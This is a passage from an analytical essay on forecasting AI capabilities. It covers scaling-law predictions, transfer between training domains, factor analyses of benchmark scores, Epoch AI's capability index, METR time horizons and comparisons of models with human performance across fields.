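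Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a neural network trained on past training runs. It uses a model's scores from the first fifth of training to predict the rest. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula based on loss. The formula did worse even though the researchers gave it the true future losses, which is further evidence that average loss leaves out information about particular skills. On new families of models, the formula's errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones.

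In a broader study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute, after the usual post-training. They then checked whether this ceiling held for newer models. On four tests, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The ceiling for hard mathematics kept rising, so later models got higher scores from the same pretraining compute.

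Forecasts therefore work reasonably well for familiar tests when the increase in compute is modest and training methods stay much the same. Performance in mathematics has departed from the trend because training methods changed, so it is unclear how much recent progress pretraining can explain.

### Whether training in one field helps in others

Zhang and colleagues found that base models scored close to the best post-trained models on knowledge tests, but well below them on mathematics and following instructions. Pretraining seems to supply most of the knowledge, while post-training adds a lot of skill in some areas. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that newer models improved on work tasks of every length, while larger models improved mainly on short tasks. This also suggests that size alone doesn't explain recent gains.

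If reinforcement learning on mathematics also made models better at law or medicine, post-training could lift many fields together. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles affects performance on the other two. The experiments used Qwen2.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, in its base version and in a version already trained to follow instructions. The model tried each problem several times, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than the rest. The table shows the percentage of problems each version got right before and after training on about 10,000 mathematics problems.

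| Version | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before | 56 | 67 | 9 |
| Base, after | 76 | 61 | 24 |
| Instruction-trained, before | 69 | 73 | 21 |
| Instruction-trained, after | 73 | 66 | 27 |

Training on mathematics helped with puzzles but hurt programming. Training on a narrower set of problems, in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, cut the base model's programming score from 67% to 30%. Training on one kind of logic puzzle raised the base model's mathematics score from 56% to 68%. Training on programming lowered the base model's score on the same mathematics test from 56% to 51%, but raised the instruction-trained model's score from 69% to 72%.

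Some of these changes probably reflect the format of the answers more than reasoning ability. On one set of puzzles, the base model's score rose from 0.3% to 21% after mathematics training, while the instruction-trained model's fell from 32% to 30%. The base model may have gained largely by learning to format its answers properly. Both models improved on the other set, so reasoning skill may have carried over there. Li's group likewise attributes the base model's losses after programming practice to rigid output that made its answers hard to extract.

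Transfer also depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six fields. Mathematics, programming and science gained considerably from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and tasks involving tables gained mainly from their own. The paper attributes this to the model's existing deep knowledge of the first group, which reinforcement learning of any kind helped it use. Training in other fields readily improved scores on the easier mathematics and programming tests, but advanced skill required training in the field itself or on much more varied data. If this explanation is right, much of the breadth still comes from pretraining, even when the visible gain comes from reinforcement learning.

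Training on mathematics may improve programming, and vice versa, because both use similar reasoning steps. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) sorts the steps in models' written reasoning into types and compares how often each type appears. Mathematics and programming differ by 0.18 on its scale, where zero means identical, barely more than the average of about 0.15 between two sets of problems within either field. Knowledge-intensive tasks differ by 0.29 from mathematics and 0.69 from programming. Training on code may therefore do little to improve performance on tasks that depend mostly on knowledge.

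Transfer can be mostly one-way, even between neighbouring fields. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics made a model better at judging programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. One reason may be that a faulty program can pass a limited set of checks, which makes the reward less reliable.

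Newer and larger models seem to lose less ability in other fields when they specialise. *ROSS* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model further on its own attempts at either mathematics or programming problems. The mathematics version improved on every programming and instruction-following test the researchers used. The programming version's average in mathematics rose from 74.2% to 75.0%. Avoiding damage to other fields is useful to developers, but gains this small would not bring a model to human level in those fields.

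These experiments suggest that transfer probably doesn't explain most of the broad progress of recent years, though they all used models much smaller than the leading ones. A simpler explanation is that developers start with a broad base model and train it in many fields at once. The six-field study found that training on an even mixture of problems improved general reasoning, with little sign of interference between fields. Fields can therefore advance together because companies work on all of them. Even a field poorly suited to reinforcement learning would gain whenever pretraining improved.

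### No natural unit of capability

Calling progress smooth or abrupt assumes a scale on which equal distances mean equal improvements. Temperature has such a scale, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that AI capability has no such scale. A higher test score usually means a better model, but going from 40% to 50% may be a much larger or smaller advance than going from 80% to 90%.

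Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so Epoch AI can combine many test scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line, whereas METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. The essay argues that the two measures show essentially the same trend on different scales. On METR's tasks, a model's time horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points added to its score, so a steady rise in score appears as exponential growth in time horizon.

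Taking either scale literally leads to odd conclusions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The ECI avoids this, but its units depend on an assumed S-shaped curve relating capability to scores. On a typical test, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve could fit the data about as well and give different distances.

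Changes in the tests can also look like changes in the models. Both measures appear to speed up in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. But researchers were then adding many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which separated models more sharply than the older ones did. METR's set similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. Scores would then rise faster once models reached the newer or longer tasks, even if the models were improving steadily. The essay calls its evidence for this far from conclusive, but the two measures may not independently confirm that progress sped up.

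The choice of scale matters much less for crossing points, the dates when AI matches a given level of human performance. If AI matches a typical accountant on a given test in one year and a typical programmer three years later, rescaling capability changes neither date. It also doesn't change the time between automating 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, although that time does depend on how researchers divide work into tasks and weight them.

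## Statistics across models: whether there is one general ability

A single capability index makes sense only if models that do better in one field usually do better in others. More than a century ago, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in people. Children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in unrelated ones, and he proposed that a general ability, g, contributed to performance in all of them. Researchers now apply Spearman's methods to AI models, treating each model as a test taker. If models' scores depend mostly on one ability, improving it could raise performance in many fields at once, as the argument for an abrupt transition requires.

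### Extracting a shared factor

Suppose four models take three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

Each model's average equals its law score. Models A and D score ten points above their average in mathematics and ten points below it in coding, while B and C do the reverse. Two numbers per model, its average and its lean towards mathematics or coding, are therefore enough to reproduce the whole table.

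Principal component analysis (PCA) computes such summaries. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. In the table, the first component gives all three tests equal weight and accounts for 88% of the variation. The second accounts for the other 12%, and gives mathematics a positive weight, coding an equal negative weight, and law zero weight. Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that the tests share from the variation specific to each test.

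The share of the first component depends mostly on how strongly the tests correlate. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, and researchers first put the scores on a common scale, then

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.7, the first component accounts for 73% of the variance. This is true whether the correlations come from a single ability or from Hanson's overlapping modules, so a large first component is compatible with both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions.

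PCA needs a score for every model on every test, and few models have taken them all. Item response theory gets around this by estimating the difficulty of the tests along with the ability of the models. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. Let α be 1, and suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, while a newer one scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one. The newer model is then two units more capable than the old one, and the hard test is two units harder than the easy one. A third model that has taken only the hard test, and scored 73%, is three units above the old model, although the two have no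 test in common.

This method assumes that one number describes a model, so the index it produces can't be evidence for that assumption. The evidence is how well the formula fits. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average.

### Epoch AI's results

Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variation in scores. Its weights are all positive, and the 12 largest, which make up 80% of the total, range only from 0.19 to 0.30. Models that rank high on this component tend to be better at science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Burnham filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which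 can make benchmarks look more correlated than they are.

The second component is much smaller and barely stands out from what random data would produce. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task as an agent, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that rank highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are from OpenAI, so Burnham calls it "Claudiness". The *Rosetta Stone* paper finds a similar pattern in its formula's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming test, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on a test that involves images.

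Epoch AI has also compared how benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for two in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

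These figures overstate the agreement, because models released years apart differ on almost everything. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of the same generation, with scores on each varying by about ten points around the average. If both averages rise from 20 in one generation to 80 in the next, pooling the two generations produces a correlation of 0.9 between the skills. Epoch AI gives METR's time horizon as a real example, since its data run from a version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.

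Krakauer (2026) tried to remove this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In a set of 19 models and five tests, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then subtracted each test's upward trend over time, leaving only how much better or worse a model was than others of its date. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share fell to 77%, so most of the agreement remained.

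Comparing models released around the same time still doesn't isolate a shared ability. Companies release small models alongside their best ones, and the small ones are worse at nearly everything because they had less compute. A stronger test would also match models on effective compute, at least roughly, and check whether those that are better at law are also better at mathematics.

### One factor or several

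Studies that use factor analysis disagree about how many abilities language models have. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models on 22 tests, most of them multiple-choice exams in a single subject. One factor accounted for 85% of the variation, whereas the general factor in people's test scores, g, accounts for 40% to 50%. The figure was the same for a second set of 88 models given different tests. Ilić excluded subjects that were too hard for most of the models, which probably strengthened the factor. Many of the models were modified versions of a few base models, such as Llama 2, so there were far fewer than 1,232 independent cases.

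In a follow-up with 591 models and 12 tests, Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, with a smaller second factor for knowledge and reading. Scores on questions about law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on medical questions. Medical scores correlated at only 0.75 with scores on a long test of mathematical word problems. On exams like these, law and medicine improve almost together, while mathematics is somewhat separate. However, the law and medicine questions mostly test knowledge, so a model that has learned more facts will do better at both.

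*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the number of parameters explains only about a quarter of the variation in the general factor. In the follow-up's data, the gains were steepest up to about ten billion parameters and more gradual beyond 30 billion.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one. They interpreted these as comprehension, next-word prediction and reasoning, which together accounted for 82% of the variation. Larger models tended to be better on all three. But models with instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches them to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning and worse at next-word prediction. If the tuning caused both differences, training that improves one ability can weaken another.

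Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Their result also conflicts with Ilić's less than it seems to. The three factors correlate with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a weaker general factor could lie above them. Most psychologists describe human intelligence this way, with g at the top and broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it.

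A deeper objection is that whether researchers find one general ability depends on which models and tests they include. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. It treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which measure much the same thing.

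The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, points out that factor analysis can detect only abilities on which models differ. If every model has an ability, or none does, no factor will represent it. This seriously limits what factor analysis can show about takeoff. Suppose no current model could manage a project lasting a year. All of them would score zero on that skill, and the statistics would still show one strong general factor. The analysis could therefore miss a bottleneck task that holds back most of the economy.

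The ADeLe Team instead defines the abilities in advance. Its method, ADeLe, uses 18 of them, including attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. The researchers rate how much of each ability a question demands, then measure how a model's success falls as the demands rise. The resulting profile predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks fairly well. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method rates the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 85% of the time. Although the 18 abilities are defined separately, they could still all improve together from one model to the next.

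Krakauer argues that the general factor is getting weaker as models specialise. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among those released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The last group contains only four models. Several of the tests had become too easy by then, and scores bunched near the maximum differ mostly by chance. When Krakauer analysed models from all periods together, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

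Krakauer also reports that after removing the general factor from the five tests, most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average, because when five tests have about equal weight, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, as in the table of four models above. That forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with PhD-level science, and simple word problems with writing short programs, which suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills.

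### The index and its trend

Epoch AI builds the ECI by applying the item response formula to 41 benchmarks, so that models earn higher scores by doing well on harder tests. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At launch, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Every score depends on all the others, so adding new models or tests can shift old results. The ADeLe Team criticises the index for this and for reducing models to one dimension.

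Epoch AI calculates that the highest ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The highest score among models without this feature had risen by six points a year. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A trend line fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026 would have predicted about 168, with a 90% chance of a score between 164 and 174.

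The new record is therefore about six points above the trend, or roughly five months of progress. This is much smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted as discontinuities. The record could be an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point".

The earlier acceleration was real on most measures but may not have been general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of progress. Three of them, the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, began rising two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, kept rising at its old rate. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data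 from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration would be hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. None of the 12 benchmarks with the most weight in Burnham's first component is specifically about law, medicine or creative writing. Rapid progress in a few fields can therefore make an index rise faster, even if other fields continue at their old pace.

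### A deep ability or many separate investments

Burnham offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

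In the deep world, one discovery could improve AI in every field, including those that no company had tried to improve. If AI sped up AI research, it would also get better at law and medicine without anyone preparing training material for them. In the contingent world, AI improves in each field about as fast as developers invest in it, so fields with little data or few paying customers fall behind. Burnham expects progress to stay broad in that case only while the industry's growth keeps funding it. Takeoff could still be fast if AI took over creating training material, because each additional field would then cost much less.

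AlphaGo fits the contingent world, while early language models fit the deep one. Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence that today's models are closer to the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries is stronger evidence, although they might spend this money even if skills carried over well. The small and uneven transfer between fields in training experiments also supports this view.

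Epoch AI's article proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether models' scores on it follow the general component. The scores should follow it in the deep world, even if no developer had trained for anything similar, and should be largely unrelated to it in the contingent world. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of benchmark.

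WeirdML shows why one correlation might not settle whether there is one general ability. Its weight in the first component is 0.26, about the same as that of ordinary benchmarks, which fits the deep world. But progress on it didn't speed up with progress on the others when training methods changed, which fits the contingent world. A sudden advance in the fields developers are targeting would be a more revealing test. If neglected fields also speed up soon afterwards, without new investment, a shared ability is the better explanation.

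### Rising together and arriving together

Even if models' scores in two fields were perfectly correlated, AI might not reach human level in both at the same time. Suppose a single capability score determines performance in every field and rises by 14 ECI points a year. If matching a typical lawyer takes a score of 150 and matching a typical engineer takes 192, AI will match the engineer three years after the lawyer. The correlation between the models' scores would be the same wherever the human level was in either field.

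Epoch AI publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering, but these don't show whether AI is closer to human mathematicians than to human engineers. The method puts every field on the same scale as the general index, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Comparing AI with humans in each field requires results from people on comparable tests.

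Even skills with nothing in common could all reach human level in the same year if developers invested enough in each. The number of factors is therefore more useful for predicting whether neglected fields will keep up than for predicting when any field will reach human level.

A model with a high general score can also perform poorly at a real job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

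## Comparisons with human performance, field by field

METR's time horizon allows a direct comparison between AI and people, because METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The model usually takes much less time. An hour of human work means roughly the same thing in any field, so time horizons can show how much AI's abilities differ between fields.

### Time horizons outside software

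METR's first tasks came almost entirely from software and AI research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks, covering subjects such as science questions, mathematics contests, programming and the use of ordinary computer programs. It models a task that takes a person time t as

chance of success = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × log₂(h / t))

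where h is the model's time horizon, c is the chance of guessing correctly, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On METR's own tasks β averages about 0.6. With no guessing, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed on 50% of 100-minute tasks, 35% of 200-minute tasks and 80% of 20-minute tasks.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score. For these, METR assumes that β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, is 0.6, and finds the horizon that would produce the score. Suppose a test has three tasks, which take people 10, 40 and 160 minutes, and a model averages 65%. Its horizon would be about 96 minutes. If success actually fell twice as steeply, the same score would mean a horizon of 77 minutes. Single estimates are therefore rough, but errors of this size are small compared with the differences METR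 found between fields.

Science questions, contest mathematics and programming all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Visual computer use, in which a model clicks and types in software made for people, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, or about one or two minutes, but was improving at a similar rate.

A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings. If horizons in both fields double every four months, computer use reaches any given horizon about 2.2 years after programming does. If they double every seven months, METR's estimate for software from 2019 to early 2025, the delay is 3.9 years.

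The exception was self-driving, where Tesla's system, which METR assessed by a different method, took about 20 months per doubling. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes 11 years. In a single year, a field that doubles every four months improves eightfold while self-driving improves by about 50%, so the gap between them grows about fivefold.

Nobody knows whether computer use is typical of fields that start far behind, because METR had hardly any others to compare it with. The paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that one weak skill was lowering performance across the whole field. But models also did poorly on the other test, where they could read the page's underlying structure.

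The measure fails for some kinds of work. On questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right for clips under two minutes and 67% for clips of 30 minutes to an hour. Extrapolating from these scores would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but that figure is a poor measure of its ability, since a person can skip to the relevant part. METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

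The human standard also varies between benchmarks. For the mathematics contest, METR assumed a student among roughly the top 250 in the United States. For one programming test, the times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. For OSWorld, the times come from demonstrations, lengthened because people completed only 72% of the tasks. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, management and nursing, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test.

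### METR's figures for 2026

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used for the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours. The estimates also came to depend more on statistical choices. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of older models.

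*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents a new version of the time-horizon measurement, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the horizon, the length of task models can finish, doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. *METR Time Horizons* had found the same rate early in the year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but the November figures show none yet. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of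 more than about 40 hours, which is close to a work week.

At this rate, one field trails another by a year for each order of magnitude between their horizons. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If every field improved as fast as software, the lagging fields would therefore trail the leading ones by several years, and by more if they improved more slowly.

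Equal ratios may not be equally hard to cover, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Computer use was near the start of that easier range in 2025. If the same pattern holds there, it could have caught up quickly at first and then slowed down, and 2.2 years would be a poor guide to any particular stage.

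Even within software, human level isn't a sharp threshold. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Nine kinds of human test taker

Another way to compare fields is to put people and models on the same scale of test scores. A single scale works poorly because most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, published an index that extends the method behind the ECI to four separate skills. The index treats nine kinds of human, from an average person to a committee of experts in the relevant field, as test takers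 alongside the models.

Each test taker has a level θ for each skill, and each test has four weights a, a difficulty d and a guessing rate g. In outline, the model is

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The sum lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. If a test gave equal weight to puzzles and science, a person at level three in puzzles and level one in science would get the same expected score as a model with those levels reversed. Many jobs need both skills at once, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. The group tried a version that required every skill together, but the calculation didn't converge. The published index could therefore make uneven models look closer to human workers than they are.

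Three of the four skills allow a comparison with recent models. The fourth consists mainly of old question-answering tests, where people appear to lead only because nobody has run the tests on new models. Six of the ten runs of the calculation produced one solution, and the other four produced another. The table shows where the best models stood at the end of August 2026.

| Skill | Solution from six runs | Solution from four runs |
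|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above all nine human groups | Almost the same |
| Long tasks done as an agent | Level with a skilled generalist; due to pass expert committees by mid-2027 | Due to pass every group soon |
| Abstract puzzles | Above the average person; due to reach experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 | Still below the average person |

The science result depends heavily on memory. On a chemistry test, experts in the field got 43% and the best model got 81%. On a set of PhD-level science questions, experts got 81% and the best model got 95%, while skilled generalists got 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Every model since 2023 beats all the human groups on this skill, although the 2023 models were plainly not better scientists than committees of scientists. The tests reward knowing a little about everything in a field, which is easier for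 a system trained on much of what people have written.

If these estimates are right, AI passed experts on scientific knowledge by 2023 but won't match them on abstract puzzles until 2027, a spread of about four years. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so the spread is equivalent to a little over four orders of magnitude of effective compute, close to Davidson's best guess for the gap between partial and full automation. The match is partly luck, because Davidson weighted tasks by wages and solving abstract puzzles isn't a paid job.

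The index also rests on very little data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and test have a score, and a typical test taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of four skills, so the group had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on the old ones. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the results depend on them as well as on the data. The two solutions fit the scores equally well but give different answers on whether models have passed the average person at puzzles. The projected dates also extend a recent trend in a straight line, and their 95% intervals stretch years beyond the central estimates.

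### The puzzle forecast and ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra soon tested that straight line. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the new model, compared with 17.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measures how many actions people need to finish each level. Astra needed fewer actions than people did on 96% of levels, which the foundation describes as effectively human parity.

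Going by the index, models would have stayed behind experts at this kind of problem until 2027. That forecast now looks too slow, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute it outright. The index measures puzzle skill mainly with two earlier versions of the test and a visual physics test, and Astra improved only from 92.5% to 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation's baseline for efficient play also differs from the index's group of experts. OpenAI ran Astra on its own software with two settings changed. It says the changes weren't designed for ARC-AGI-3, but they may account for part of the difference from other models.

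A rise from 18% to nearly 100% in one release is still a very abrupt change in a field where people had a large and well-publicised lead. OpenAI's own scores show much smaller gains in other fields from the same release.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | 17.8% | 99.9% |
| Scientific work on a computer (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Professional workflows (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
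| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Health care (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Life sciences (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

All seven scores went up, so the gains were broad, but they ranged from less than half a percentage point to 82 points. Some of that variation is due to the tests, since percentage points aren't equal units of improvement. But mathematics started with a much higher score than health care or life sciences and still gained nearly 15 points, while those two fields gained about three points or less.

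Only the first row has a human baseline. The human result on the original OSWorld can't serve as one for computer use, because Astra was tested on version 2.0, which is a different test and gives credit for partly finished tasks. This holds even though people completed 72% of tasks on the original and Astra scored almost exactly that on the new version. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, down from 75 for the previous model, but that is machine time and doesn't give a time horizon.

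### Mathematics, physics, robots and research judgement

AI has surpassed the best humans most clearly in mathematics. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859. GPT-6 Astra had already helped with smaller results on primes. For more than a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it further, to 186.

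Results like these are measured against the best that anyone has ever published, a far higher standard than a typical professional's work. However, they don't show how often models succeed. A model that solves one famous problem may fail on many others, and people chose which problems to attempt and in some cases worked on them too.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, but it has no human score for comparison. The model got the right final answer on 49. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. Several of the model's answers first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors, so experts working under the same conditions would probably not have scored 50 out of 50 either. AI may well have surpassed experts at this task. However, the problems were well defined, and a large part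 of a physicist's job is deciding which calculations are worth doing.

Robot control is much less advanced. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid body and ten tasks. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model built mainly to work with text and images, but poor for a machine that has to be trusted near people. It can't count as a crossing point until someone measures how often a person succeeds with the same simulated body and controls.

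The weakest results are in research judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already compared. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, luck alone moves a score by about five points in either direction, so 60% is only weak evidence of any skill, while the human figure is well above chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models, which now lead in mathematics. Two scored near chance and one below it, which shows no progress or a decline.

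METR's November tasks gave similar results. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In all these cases the standard is other people's opinion, so a model could in principle be right where the experts are wrong, but that seems unlikely to explain why the staff found none of the evaluations useful.

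Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice, which limits what reinforcement learning can do here. But difficulty of checking doesn't explain all the weak results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's own research, where agents succeed at 79% of jobs that involve checking on a training run and 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeed at only about 25% of complex programming tasks on the systems that run trained models, even though such code should be among the easier things to check. Success rates therefore vary widely within one company and one profession, and the strong and weak results don't simply divide into calculation and judgement.

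### How much the baseline matters

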